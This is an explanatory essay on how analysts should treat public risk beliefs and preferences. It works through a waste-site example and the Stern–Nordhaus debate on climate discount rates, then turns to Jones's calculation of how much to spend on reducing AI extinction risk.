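The public and the experts disagree widely about some risks, and experts can explain the evidence only to people who are willing to believe them. In 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 88% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. An analyst who records what the public wants done about such food may be recording preferences based on a mistaken belief. If she ignores those preferences, she may also ignore values that don't depend on the mistake. What she should do depends partly on why people disagree with the experts.

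### Slips of reasoning

In *Misfearing*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2006) argues that people sometimes fear things that pose no significant danger and sometimes neglect serious risks. He attributes this to bounded rationality. People have limited time and attention, so they rely on mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes fail badly. One shortcut is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People therefore tend to overestimate the risk of tornadoes and murder, which make the news, and underestimate the risk of diabetes. Another is to judge a technology by a general feeling about it. People who learn only that a new technology is risky tend to conclude that it also has few benefits.

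If this explanation is right, people who reason more carefully should agree with the experts more, and on many topics they do. Americans who know more science and reflect more are more likely to agree with scientists about artificial sweeteners and mobile-phone radiation, whatever their cultural outlook.

Margolis explains the mistake differently in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*. He starts from a list of 19 features that go with public concern, such as unfamiliarity, involuntary exposure and harm to children. He suspects that people often use these features to justify a fear they already have, whereas the usual interpretation is that the public cares about things that experts ignore. The list omits the number of people likely to be hurt, yet danger is the first thing people mention when asked why they are worried. It does include dread, but he compares explaining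 concern by dread to explaining why some marriages last by saying that the couple have a happy home.

People also apply the features unevenly. In 1986 a truck carrying low-level nuclear waste got stuck under an overpass in New York. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked, but local reporters covered it intensively, which they would probably not have done if the truck had been carrying furniture. People's fear of a hazard can therefore give it a bad "accident history", which can in turn make them more afraid.

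Margolis thinks that people often see only one side of a choice. If they notice both the danger and the cost of precautions, they weigh one against the other. If they notice only the danger, they think "better safe than sorry", and if they notice only the cost, they think "waste not, want not". A one-in-a-million chance of cancer makes people imagine somebody with cancer, but a million dollars wasted by the Department of Energy doesn't make them imagine anything specific. Experts are used to thinking about what else the money could be spent on.

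If Margolis is right, fear should drop quickly once it becomes obvious to people what they lose by being cautious. His example is saccharin, an artificial sweetener that counted as a carcinogen by the usual regulatory standards. When the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban it, the public pressed Congress to stop the ban. The case fits his theory, but it also fits the older one, since people choose to use sweeteners and may tolerate risks more when they have chosen them.

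### Loyalties

Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, argues that Sunstein leaves out culture. In Kahan's view, people adopt whatever attitude to a risk best expresses the kind of society they want. He and his collaborators place people on two scales, hierarchical to egalitarian and individualist to communitarian. Hierarchical individualists tend to think industrial pollution is a minor risk, because regulating it would cast doubt on business leaders and markets. Egalitarians already distrust industry and readily believe it is dangerous.

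This would explain why people's opinions on unrelated risks are correlated. Americans who deny global warming are likely to think that nuclear power is safe and to want less gun control. Bad reasoning alone can't easily explain the pattern, because people who disagree with scientists about the climate may agree with them about reactors.

Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested the idea in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream and had to say whether the cream worked. To see why this is hard, suppose that 225 of the 300 people who used the cream got better, and so did 102 of the 120 who didn't use it. The larger number makes the cream look good, but

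225 ÷ 300 = 75%

102 ÷ 120 = 85%,

so the people who used it did worse. Fewer than half of the participants solved the problem. Those who were good with numbers did better, whatever their politics.

Other participants saw a similar table about cities that had or hadn't passed a gun-control law. When the right answer was that crime had fallen, liberals tended to find it, especially if they were good with numbers. Conservatives rarely did, and being good with numbers didn't help them. When the right answer was that crime had risen, the pattern reversed.

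Kahan concluded that skill in reasoning can drive people further apart. This conclusion is doubtful, because Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. But if there is no association, skill doesn't reduce such reasoning either, so an analyst has less reason to hope that a clearer explanation will win people over.

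Sunstein replies that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, partly because people are influenced by those around them. He may be right, but an analyst would still need different remedies for different mistakes. Statistics may change the mind of someone who overestimates the risk of tornadoes because of the news, but someone who distrusts the statistics because they seem to threaten her way of life may first need reassurance that they don't. In a 2015 experiment by Kahan and others, hierarchical individualists took a study of climate change more seriously if they had first read about geoengineering, which uses large-scale technology to counteract warming and leaves plenty of room for private enterprise.

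Analysts could abuse this technique. Kahan cites a French law that offered something to every side. It allowed abortion only in an "emergency", but it didn't define the term, and nobody could question a woman who declared an emergency. Conservatives who accepted the law because of the emergency requirement got very little in return. An agency could win over a town in the same way by setting up a residents' safety committee with no power to close the site.

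### Values and blunders

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein wrote that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders." He would get the facts from experts and the values from people's willingness to pay, then combine them in a cost-benefit analysis. He also supports the power of a central US office to reject health and environmental rules on the basis of such analyses.

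Kahan answers that scientists may know more about the size of a risk, but have no special competence to say what vision of society the law should express. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, hold that officials genuinely committed to democracy may not simply dismiss popular views of risk as products of bounded rationality. But Kahan worries that deferring to these views could let people use fear to make the law condemn those they dislike. He thinks many people who call for controls on promiscuity in the name of public health mainly want to mark gay people as deviant. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, even suggest that the best defence of Sunstein's programme might be that expert cost-benefit analysis keeps such battles out of the law.

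Sunstein's rule is attractive, but analysts can't apply it by sorting the public's demands into values and mistakes, because a demand for a policy usually combines a value with a belief, just as expected utility combines utilities with probabilities. Someone who wants to ban a pesticide may have the right figures and care a great deal about the harm. Willingness to pay doesn't isolate the values either, since the amounts people state depend on how the question is asked, and analysts typically discard the answers of people who refuse to name a price.

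Kahan's argument has a different weakness. A belief about how often waste containers leak is true or false, and it does not become a value because somebody's loyalties led her to it. Her neighbour's loyalties may have led him to the opposite belief. Kahan and Slovic concede that they overstated their position if they seemed to say that democracy must respect every culturally based belief, however mistaken.

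A better version of Sunstein's rule is that policy should follow the preferences people would have if they had their facts right. Kahan and colleagues doubt that having the facts right would change people's preferences much, because people would find other reasons to support the policies that suit their worldview. They may be too pessimistic, since in some experiments people who felt less need to defend their identity moved closer to their opponents on policy as well as on the facts.

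### A resident and a waste site

Suppose an agency wants to bury hazardous waste outside a town, and a resident opposes it. She thinks the site is likely to leak. She also dreads cancer more than other ways of dying, and thinks it unfair for her town to take waste from a city 200 miles away. The alternative is a site in the desert, where a leak would hurt nobody, but the longer truck journeys would cause an expected 0.04 deaths in road accidents.

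She puts the chance of a serious leak at 1 in 10, while the agency's engineers put it at 1 in 1,000. Both think a leak would cause 20 cancer deaths.

Her estimate: 1/10 × 20 = 2 expected deaths

Engineers' estimate: 1/1,000 × 20 = 0.02 expected deaths

By her estimate the desert is much safer, but by the engineers' estimate the town is. The analyst should correct her, but should also tell her how uncertain the engineers are. If the evidence fits any figure from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 200, the expected deaths range from 0.004 to 0.1, and at the top of that range the desert is safer. The evidence therefore rules out an estimate of 1 in 10 but not one of 1 in 200. The resident may also know something the engineers don't. If they assumed yearly inspections, and she used to work at a plant that skipped them, the engineers may need to revise their estimate.

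Suppose she accepts the figure of 1 in 1,000. She may still oppose the site because of her dread of cancer. If she considers one death from cancer as bad as w deaths on the road, she will prefer the desert when

w × 0.02 > 0.04,

which means when w is greater than 2. If her w is 3, she can accept all the engineers' figures and still oppose the site.

Facts can correct part of her dread. If she believes that cancer patients always die in untreated pain, a doctor can tell her otherwise. An analyst could also ask whether she has tested her house for radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. If she hasn't, she might decide that she cares less about cancer than she thought, or she might order a test. Margolis observes that people who are terrified of flying or spiders may come to see their fear as excessive and try to overcome it, and she may feel the same way about her fear of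 cancer. But she may say, on reflection, that months of illness are worse than a sudden death, and an analyst can't use leak statistics to prove her wrong.

The engineers can do even less about her complaint of unfairness. If she believes that officials chose the town because it is poor, the officials' records might show that they chose it for its clay. But if the city gets the benefits while the town gets the waste without being asked, she would have a complaint even if the risk were one in a million. A smaller risk makes the burden lighter, but it also gives her more reason to ask why the city can't keep the waste itself.

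An analyst can still argue with her. Margolis notes that we usually think people selfish if they demand complete protection whatever the effect on others, and the desert route would put truck drivers and other road users at risk. Cross, in *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values*, takes this criticism much further, arguing that policies based on public dread tend to protect prosperous people at the expense of poorer ones. Companies put waste sites where the neighbours are least able to protest. Farm workers faced more danger after pressure from environmentalists led to DDT being replaced with pesticides that break down faster but are more immediately poisonous.

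Cross also distrusts dread of new technology because it resembles dread of immigrants and other outsiders. He admits there is a moral difference, and it seems large enough to undermine the comparison, since avoiding food additives doesn't wrong anyone the way prejudice against a neighbour does. The example of the farm workers is a better argument, because the resident may not have thought about who would bear the risk if her town refused the waste, and she may care about them a good deal.

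If the resident accepts the engineers' figure and still opposes the site, the analyst learns only that she has some other reason, and has to ask what it is. Sometimes the stated worry about leaks is a pretext. Someone who agrees that a factory's fumes are harmless and still wants it closed might just dislike industry, but this resident's other reasons are respectable.

### Taking the mistakes out

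Several theorists have tried to define which preferences should count once people's mistakes are corrected. The philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind without pressure from others. This process removes desires that depend on false beliefs, and some that come from unusual experiences. If the resident dreads cancer because she watched one exceptionally terrible death, her dread might fade once she had pictured many ordinary cases. If it didn't fade, Brandt would call it rational, and he would have to say the same of a cruel desire that survived.

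In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist Harsanyi excludes more preferences. He defines what is good for society in terms of people's preferences, but counts only their "true" preferences, which are informed preferences formed in a suitable state of mind. He also excludes antisocial preferences such as sadism and malice.

Harsanyi also leaves moral preferences, in which people give everyone's interests the same weight, out of the total. He counts only personal preferences, in which people favour themselves and their families. The resident's wish to live away from the waste would count, but her view that the site is unfair to the rest of the town would not count separately. To judge the site morally, Harsanyi would ask which option she would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected. She would then choose the option with the best average result, and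 the fact that one town bears the burden would matter only if it changed that average.

In *Laundering preferences*, the political philosopher Goodin (2010) compares two ways to stop nasty preferences from producing nasty policies. An output filter lets people's preferences count but rules out certain results, as a constitutional right does. An input filter excludes some preferences from the start. Goodin prefers input filters and thinks people's own preferences can justify them. For example, a smoker's purchases suggest that she wants cigarettes, but if she keeps trying and failing to quit, he takes those attempts as better evidence of her deeper preferences. An analyst could discount the resident's dread in the same way if the resident wished to be rid of it.

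Goodin also thinks that making decisions together forces people to launder their preferences to some extent. A man who dislikes the site because trucks will pass his golf course will probably talk about children's safety at the public meeting. He may come to care more about the children, or he may just be hiding his real reason.

### What the filters decide

Suppose that all 100 adults in a small town oppose the site. Forty oppose it only because they overestimate leaks, 25 because they dread cancer, 20 because they think it unfair, and 15 because it would employ foreigners whom they don't want as neighbours. If the analyst corrects the facts, 60 objections remain, which is still a majority. Any further exclusions would lower the count without correcting anyone's beliefs about leaks. If she also excludes hostility to foreigners, as Harsanyi presumably would, 45 objections remain and the majority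 is gone. Discounting dread as well would leave 20. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses excluding, or "laundering", several kinds of preference, including political and moral ones. If she excluded those too, no objections would remain.

Few people would regret losing the 15 hostile objections. The filter that removes them expresses a good value, but an analyst who reports only that 45% of residents object hides that value judgment. She could instead count everybody and rely on anti-discrimination law to prevent the worst results. But Goodin points out that preferences that can't produce a forbidden result can still influence the choice among the permitted ones. Hostile residents couldn't legally keep foreigners out, but they could still change which of two lawful sites is chosen. The analyst can deal with this by reporting both totals and saying what she removed.

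The example also assumes that the analyst knows what people would want if she corrected their beliefs, which nobody can observe. She can often be fairly sure that people would abandon their present view if they knew the facts, but much less sure what they would want instead. The resident might accept the site, accept it in return for compensation, or propose that every town keep its own waste.

Analysts can't even assume that people who overestimate a risk would pay less to reduce it if they knew the truth. Johansson-Stenman (2002), in *Environmental Policy When People's Preferences Are Inconsistent, Non-Welfaristic, or Simply Not Developed*, explains that people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones, so their estimates may change less than the risks do. Suppose that removing radon from a town's water would cut a resident's risk of death from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000,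 but she thinks it would fall from 12 in 10,000 to 11 in 10,000. If she values risk at $10 million per statistical life, she will offer

$10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = $1,000

for the reduction she perceives. The real reduction is worth $2,000 to her. She thinks the water is more dangerous than it is, but would pay twice as much to treat it if she knew the facts.

Informing a sample of residents and asking them again, as public forums do, is probably the best method available, although whoever informs them may steer them. But Johansson-Stenman describes a case in which it might fail. After drinking water containing radon for decades, people learn that it raises their risk of lung cancer. They can't undo the exposure or afford to move, so they may persuade themselves that the danger is small. They would then be willing to pay less to clean up the water, although cleaning it would do them just as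 much good. He concludes that policy should ultimately aim at people's welfare and treat their preferences as evidence of it.

Harsanyi could reply that people who fool themselves aren't reasoning carefully, so these aren't their true preferences. But then someone has to judge who is fooling themselves. Goodin thinks that public officials can judge some uncertain and long-term matters better than the people affected, because officials have no personal stake. Johansson-Stenman is less confident about experts, who have a stake in their own methods. An economist who has spent years on a climate model that leaves out catastrophes will be tempted to conclude that catastrophes wouldn't change the results much.

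### Information that changes the person

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and also change what they care about. Her main real-life example is having a first child, and her fictional one is becoming a vampire. Nobody can know what being a vampire is like before becoming one. Those who have become vampires all recommend it, but the change has also altered their tastes.

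Full information about cancer would presumably include what it is like to have it, which no leaflet can tell the resident. Patients rate life with an illness higher than people without it do, which suggests that getting cancer might also change what she wants. If having cancer would make her less afraid of it, it isn't obvious that the preferences she would have then should decide what happens to her now, while she is frightened.

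The philosopher David Sobel also objects that nobody could have all the relevant experiences in mind at once. Part of the experience of living an Amish life may be not knowing any other kind, so a person who had lived many kinds of life couldn't fully grasp that one and compare it with the rest.

One reply is that people can learn from others' experience. Paul doubts that an individual can find out this way how she herself would change. But an analyst advising on a policy for a million people can survey patients and report how many adapt, without needing to know how each person would change.

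The philosopher Peter Railton offers another reply. He asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. The calmer, informed woman might not mind the waste site for herself, but could still see that her frightened earlier self would be miserable beside it. This reply works as long as she still cares about the person she used to be.

Most corrections don't raise this problem, since learning that the leak risk is 1 in 1,000 won't change the resident's values unless her distrust of the agency is part of a wider view of society. In that case, she might have to give up some of the values the analyst wants to record in order to believe the agency's figure. An analyst who combined her old values with the new figure would be describing a set of values and beliefs that she has never held together and might never hold.

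### How far an analyst may go

These objections count heavily against replacing the resident's preference with a prediction of what she would want, but very little against telling her the engineers' figure and asking her again. The analyst should say plainly that 1 in 10 is wrong and give the range and the assumptions behind it. The analyst must not treat the resident's agreement about the figure as consent to the site.

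The analyst may also ask the resident why she fears cancer from waste but hasn't tested her house for radon. The resident might say that the radon is her own business, while the agency is imposing the waste on her. That would be a good answer, and the analyst would have missed it if she had silently "corrected" the inconsistency.

The analyst may also criticise the resident's ends, as long as she does so openly and gives reasons. If she tells the resident that his dread of cancer could lead to more deaths on the road, he can think about the claim and answer it. Some public health campaigns instead use "denormalization", a strategy of discouraging smoking by making it seem socially abnormal. *Shaping People's Preferences* discusses this strategy as an example of policies that try to change what a whole population wants. A smoker can't argue with a general feeling that smokers are outcasts,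 as she could with a doctor who says that she should care more about her health.

She may answer that she has considered the road deaths and still thinks one cancer death is as bad as three road deaths. In that case the analyst should report her figure of three to the agency, with any objection noted beside it. If the agency uses a different number, it should state publicly that the number is its own, so that the town knows whom to argue with.

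## What happened when economists faced this choice over climate change?

Economists who study climate change have argued for decades about whether to record people's preferences or reason about what they should be. Cutting emissions costs money now and prevents damage that will mostly happen decades or centuries later, so anyone who compares the two must decide how much a future dollar counts today. Discounting means counting future costs and benefits for less than present ones, and the discount rate sets how quickly their value falls with each year of delay. At a rate of r, damage that happens in t years is worth

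damage ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

today. At a rate of 1.4%, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $249,000 now. At 5.5% it counts as about $4,700, so a government using the lower rate would spend up to 53 times as much to prevent it.

The lower rate comes from the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern led for the British government and published in 2006. The higher one is often attributed to William Nordhaus, a Yale economist known for his models of climate and the economy. Stern called for deep cuts in emissions straight away, while Nordhaus thought cuts should start modestly and become steeper as the world got richer. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves traces their disagreement almost entirely to the discount rate.

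### The Ramsey rule

Both sides used a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ (delta), is impatience, or how much less a society values well-being for each year it has to wait. The symbol g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. The formula therefore contains two reasons to discount. People may care less about what happens later, and those who live later will probably be richer and need the dollar less.

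Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and g at 1.3%, which gives

0.1% + (1 × 1.3%) = 1.4%.

Growth of 1.3% a year would make people about 3.6 times as rich after a century. With η at 1, a loss of $1 million would matter to them about as much as a loss of $275,000 matters to us, and the 0.1% lowers this to $249,000. So nearly all of Stern's discount comes from growth. The 0.1% allows for the chance that something other than climate change wipes out humanity, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. Stern added nothing for impatience, because he thought well-being should count equally whenever it occurs.

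Sources differ on Nordhaus's rate. Greaves lists a δ of 1%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which give a rate of 5%. A δ of 1.5% would raise it to 5.5%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives his long-term rate as 4.5%. The $1 million of damage is worth about $7,600 today at 5% and $12,300 at 4.5%, so he is far from Stern at any of these rates.

With Greaves's inputs, most of the gap between the two discount rates comes from wealth, not impatience, since ηg is 4% for Nordhaus and 1.3% for Stern. But in earlier work Nordhaus had used an η of 1, like Stern, and a δ that started at 3%. With those values, his model estimated the harm from an extra ton of carbon at about $13, compared with about $310 in the Stern Review. Putting Stern's δ into Nordhaus's model raised its estimate from $13 to about $150, so impatience explained a large part of the difference between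 the two estimates.

### Describing and prescribing

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, named the two sides the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) credits the distinction to a chapter that Kenneth Arrow and five colleagues wrote for the panel's 1996 report. The descriptive approach uses the discount rates that savers and investors apply in their everyday decisions. The prescriptive approach uses ethical arguments to decide what rate people ought to apply. According to *Discounting*, a section of the IPCC's third report, the descriptive approach led to rates of at least 6%, while prescriptive rates started at around 2%.

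The descriptive approach is a version of the recording stance. The prescriptive approach resembles the advisory stance, but an adviser gives people reasons they can reject, while an economist who puts her own δ into a model builds her ethics into the result. If people can't see the δ and ask for a different one, she is deciding for them rather than advising them.

Arrow and his colleagues don't seem to have been sure which approach they favoured. Greaves points out that they warned in their chapter that overriding market prices on ethical grounds "opens the door to irreconcilable inconsistencies", but called the choice of rate a question of values in their summary for policymakers. The two statements can be reconciled. A government that used 1.4% for climate policy and 6% for everything else might turn down a vaccination programme that would do future people more good than its climate policy.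 That is a reason to use the same rate for all policies, but the government would still have to decide which rate to use.

### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, concluded that Stern's case for immediate action depended decisively on a near-zero δ combined with a particular assumption about how people value consumption. One of his objections was that these numbers didn't fit the evidence. He cited returns on investment of around 6%. Even if the true figure were only 4%, Stern's growth rate would require a different δ or a different η:

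2.7% + (1 × 1.3%) = 4%

0.1% + (3 × 1.3%) = 4%

We can't determine from the market which of these is right. The first describes people who care much less about future well-being. The second describes people who count all generations almost equally but are very reluctant to take money from a poorer generation and give it to a richer one. Both groups would discount at 4% as long as the economy grew at 1.3%. If growth stopped, the first group would discount at 2.7% and the second at 0.1%, so $1 million of damage in a century would be worth about $70,000 today to the first group and $905,000 to the second. An analyst who had recorded only the 4% wouldn't know what either group wanted in a future without growth, which is one of the futures a climate policy is supposed to guard against.

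Nordhaus also thought that Stern's numbers had absurd consequences. In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), he imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that does no harm until 2200 and then reduces world output by 0.01% every year for ever. He calculated that spending 15% of a year's world consumption today, or about $7 trillion, to remove it would pass Stern's test. A rough check gives a smaller figure. With η at 1, losing 0.01% of consumption counts the same however rich people are, so only δ shrinks the loss. At 0.1% a year, all the years after 2200 together count as much as about 820 years now, and 820 × 0.01% is about 8% of a year's consumption, which is still trillions of dollars to prevent a loss that nobody in 2200 would notice.

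Arrow had a similar worry about sacrifice. He calculated that, on some plausible assumptions, a δ of zero would oblige people to save more than two-thirds of their income for later generations who would be richer anyway. Some economists reply that he should have raised η instead of δ. Raising η can produce a rate close to Nordhaus's, as in the second equation above, while still counting all generations equally, as Stern does.

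The wrinkle and the savings rate are good reasons to doubt Stern's combination of numbers, but they are ethical ones. No interest rate shows that saving two-thirds of one's income is too much to ask. When Nordhaus calls a result absurd, he relies, as Stern did, on a judgement about what people owe their descendants.

Nordhaus's best-known complaint was that Stern had imposed his own ethics on everyone else. In a passage that Greaves quotes, Nordhaus wrote that the Review took the viewpoint of a planner in charge of the whole world, "perhaps stoking the dying embers of the British Empire". He called this "Government House utilitarianism", a phrase for colonial rule based on a moral theory that the subjects don't share. The economist Martin Weitzman accused Stern of paternalism for ignoring the preference for the present that people show when they save and invest.

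Stern could have used other ethical views. Nordhaus lists several, including that each generation should leave its successor at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and technology as well as machines. Another is that society should do the most it can for its poorest generation. If growth continues, that is probably the present one, so on this view people alive today should spend more on themselves. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, add that Stern neglected agent-relative ethics, which allows people to give more weight to those close to them. They think this view probably matches public attitudes around the world.

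Several philosophers answer that people may favour their own children even though strangers' well-being is worth just as much. A positive δ is also an odd way to express closeness. A woman may care more about her grandchildren than about people in the 22nd century, but that doesn't mean she cares 1% less about people in 2151 than about people in 2150, since she will never meet any of them. Beckerman and Hepburn's point about public attitudes is harder to dismiss. If most people do favour those close to them, a government that applies strict impartiality on their behalf should at least tell them it is doing so.

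### Is an interest rate a vote?

Nordhaus and Weitzman's complaint about paternalism assumes that market rates reveal what the public thinks about future generations. But people who haven't been born don't save or borrow, so their interests affect the market only as far as living people care about them. Living people also save mostly for themselves. A man who borrows at 20% to go on holiday shows impatience for his own pleasures, not how much he cares about future generations. Greaves likewise distinguishes discounting later parts of one's own life from discounting other people's lives. Market rates also depend on how much money each person saves or borrows, so a billionaire influences them far more than a cleaner does. Critics of cost-benefit analysis who distinguish consumers from citizens would say that market rates reflect people's choices as consumers rather than their judgments as citizens.

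Perhaps a democratic government should still follow its voters if they really care less about later generations. The economist Stephen Marglin thought so, taking it as axiomatic that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of current members of the political community. Arthur Pigou, writing three decades earlier, thought that governments were trustees for unborn people and should protect them from our "irrational discounting". Interest rates can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whose interests a government should serve.

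Greaves mentions another reply, that the Stern Review contributed to democratic debate rather than replacing it. Nobody had to adopt its 1.4% discount rate, and Nordhaus was free to publish his objections, as he did within weeks. This reply defends Stern only to the extent that readers could tell how much his results depended on his ethical assumptions. Many people who heard that climate change could cost as much as 20% of the world's output, "now and forever", would not have known that the figure relied heavily on damage after 2100. Nordhaus notes that in one of the Review's gloomier scenarios, the average loss was under 1% of output in 2050 and 2.9% in 2100.

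The strongest argument for market rates is that they are evidence of what else the money could do. This argument doesn't rely on democracy, and it matters even to somebody who gives future people exactly the same weight as herself. Suppose a project costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of damage in 100 years. It easily passes at Stern's rate. But if the government invested the $50,000 at 5.5% instead, it would have about $10.6 million after a century, and the people alive then would presumably prefer that.

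However, this argument requires that somebody invests the money and leaves it alone for a century. If people would otherwise spend the $50,000 on themselves, their descendants would get nothing, so the project is better for those descendants. Greaves therefore separates the question of whether a project is better than consuming the money now, which the Ramsey rule answers, from whether some other investment would be better still. The 5.5% also has to include effects on everybody. A coal-fired power station may earn 5.5% for its owners only because they don't pay for the damage it does to the climate. Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, calls the attempt to take the rate from markets "fatally flawed" for climate change.

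Economists can accept parts of both approaches. In *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*, Kelleher distinguishes five ways of choosing a discount rate, rejects two, and argues that the other three are compatible to some degree.

### Whose behaviour, and which?

Baum (2009), in *Description, prescription and the choice of discount rates*, argues that an economist who decides to describe rather than prescribe still has to make ethical judgements about which individuals belong to "society", how to describe their discounting, and how to combine the results.

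The figures differ widely depending on which behaviour an analyst records. Drupp and colleagues cite average worldwide returns, after inflation, of about 0.8% on short-term government bills and 1.8% on government bonds between 1900 and 2016. Nordhaus looked at returns on capital in general.

| What people invest in | Yearly return after inflation | Value today of $1 million of damage in 100 years |
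|---|---|---|
| Government bills | 0.8% | $451,000 |
| Government bonds | 1.8% | $168,000 |
| Capital in general | about 6% | $2,900 |

All three returns reflect what investors did, and they are further apart than Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates. Stern's 1.4% falls between the returns on bills and bonds, so an economist with no interest in ethics could have chosen a similar rate. The returns also depend on the period. Since 2000, bills have returned −0.5% a year and bonds 4.8%.

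Some of these differences have a technical explanation. Capital earns more than bills partly because it is riskier, and economists have theories about when a public project should carry a similar premium. A low rate is appropriate if cutting emissions helps most in futures where the world has become poor, because it then works like insurance, but the rate should be higher if it helps most when the world is rich. Economists can investigate which is the case without doing any ethics, but they can't find out in the same way whether any investor's behaviour is a good guide to what a society wants for people who will live in 2150.

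Combining people's preferences is no easier. If half the citizens of a country would discount at 1% and half at 5%, the $1 million of damage is worth about $370,000 today to the first group and about $7,600 to the second. An analyst who averages the two rates gets 3%, which makes the damage worth $52,000. If she averages the two valuations instead, she gets about $189,000, equivalent to a single rate of 1.7%. Either way, she has recorded everyone's preferences accurately. The second method also gives the patient half more influence as the damage moves further into the future, because the impatient half value it at almost nothing. At 300 years, the equivalent rate is about 1.2%.

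The same arithmetic applies if the analyst is unsure which rate is right, and it is one reason some governments have used rates that fall over time. British guidance from 2003 started at 3.5% (a δ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%) and fell to 2% for effects 126 to 200 years away. A 2005 French report recommended 4% for the first 30 years and 2% after that. Greaves concludes that people exaggerate how unusual Stern was when they compare his 1.4% with the rates economists use for short projects.

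The question of who belongs to "society" comes up again with the growth term, because the simple Ramsey rule treats everyone alive at the same time as equally rich. Most of the people who would pay to cut emissions live in rich countries, and many who would benefit live in poor ones. If a family with a tenth of the paying family's income sees that income grow at Stern's 1.3% a year, its descendants in a century will still have only about 36% as much as the paying family has today. With η at 1, an extra dollar is then worth almost three times as much to them as to the family that gave it up. For a transfer between these two families, the wealth effect is a reason to give the future dollar more weight than the present one.

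### A survey of the experts

Drupp and his colleagues wanted to know how widely economists disagreed, and about what. They searched leading economics journals and found 627 people who had published on social discounting since 2000. In 2014 they asked each of them to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects more than 100 years away. The experts gave their own values for growth, δ, η and the risk-free interest rate, then the discount rate they would recommend and the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable with. They also divided 100 points between "normative issues, involving justice towards future generations" and "descriptive issues", meaning forecasts of returns on financial assets. The researchers analysed 197 responses, of which 185 included numbers.

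The median recommendation was 2%, and individual answers ran from 0% to 10%. More than three-quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. The experts agreed much more than the public quarrel suggested, but rates within that range still give very different results. The $1 million of damage is worth about $370,000 at 1% and $52,000 at 3%.

The experts disagreed most about impatience. The most common value for δ was zero, and 38% of them chose a value between 0% and 0.1%, as Stern had. But the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and one answer was 8%. The median inputs fit the Ramsey rule closely, since 0.5% + (1 × 1.6%) is 2.1%. Yet when Drupp and colleagues applied the rule to each expert's own inputs, the result often differed a good deal from the rate that expert had recommended. The experts' written comments suggest that this was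 because many wanted to allow for things the rule omits, such as uncertainty and the growing scarcity of natural environments.

On average, the experts gave 61.5 points to normative issues and 38.5 to descriptive ones, with medians of 70 and 30. Four in five thought both mattered. Only 5% relied entirely on financial returns, while 14% gave them no weight. Someone who cared only about financial returns would be expected to recommend a rate about 2 percentage points higher than someone who cared only about justice.

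So a large majority of the people who know most about discounting didn't think they could do it by only recording preferences. But their answers don't show that they are good at the ethical part. The researchers chose them for their publications in economics, and some expressed concern in their comments about limited expertise. The researchers also acknowledge that choosing highly ranked journals may have left out economists from developing countries, where much of the damage from climate change will happen.

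A government could adopt a rate of 2% because most of these economists would accept it, and that rate might be sensible. But the government would then be recording the preferences of fewer than 200 academics, and would need to explain why those should count for more than the preferences of savers or voters. Some of the economists seem to have recognized this problem, because they recommended that the public take part in the decision.

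## What follows for AI if existing preferences set the budget?

Climate economists had to argue about future generations because most of the damage will happen after today's adults have died. An AI catastrophe might happen within a decade or two and kill people who are alive now, so an analyst could try to set a budget for preventing it using only what living people already pay for their own safety. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this with the value of a statistical life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025).

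### From $10 million to 5% of GDP

US regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million. If a woman faces a 1% chance that AI will kill her, removing that risk is worth

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to her. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so this is more than everything the country produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones gives as 5% of GDP (it is nearer 6%). He gets this figure without counting future generations at all.

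The $100,000 is the most she should pay to remove the whole risk, and no known measure would do that. Jones therefore builds a model in which a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety. The more she spends on safety, the more each dollar left for consumption matters to her, and the less safety each extra dollar buys. She should stop when the next dollar would do her as much good spent on consumption as on safety.

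In Jones's main case, a 1% risk of extinction hangs over the next ten years. Half of it would remain however much people spent. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest, so

remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)ⁿ

where n is the number of years' worth of GDP spent. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That makes n equal to 1.58 and brings the risk down to 0.67%.

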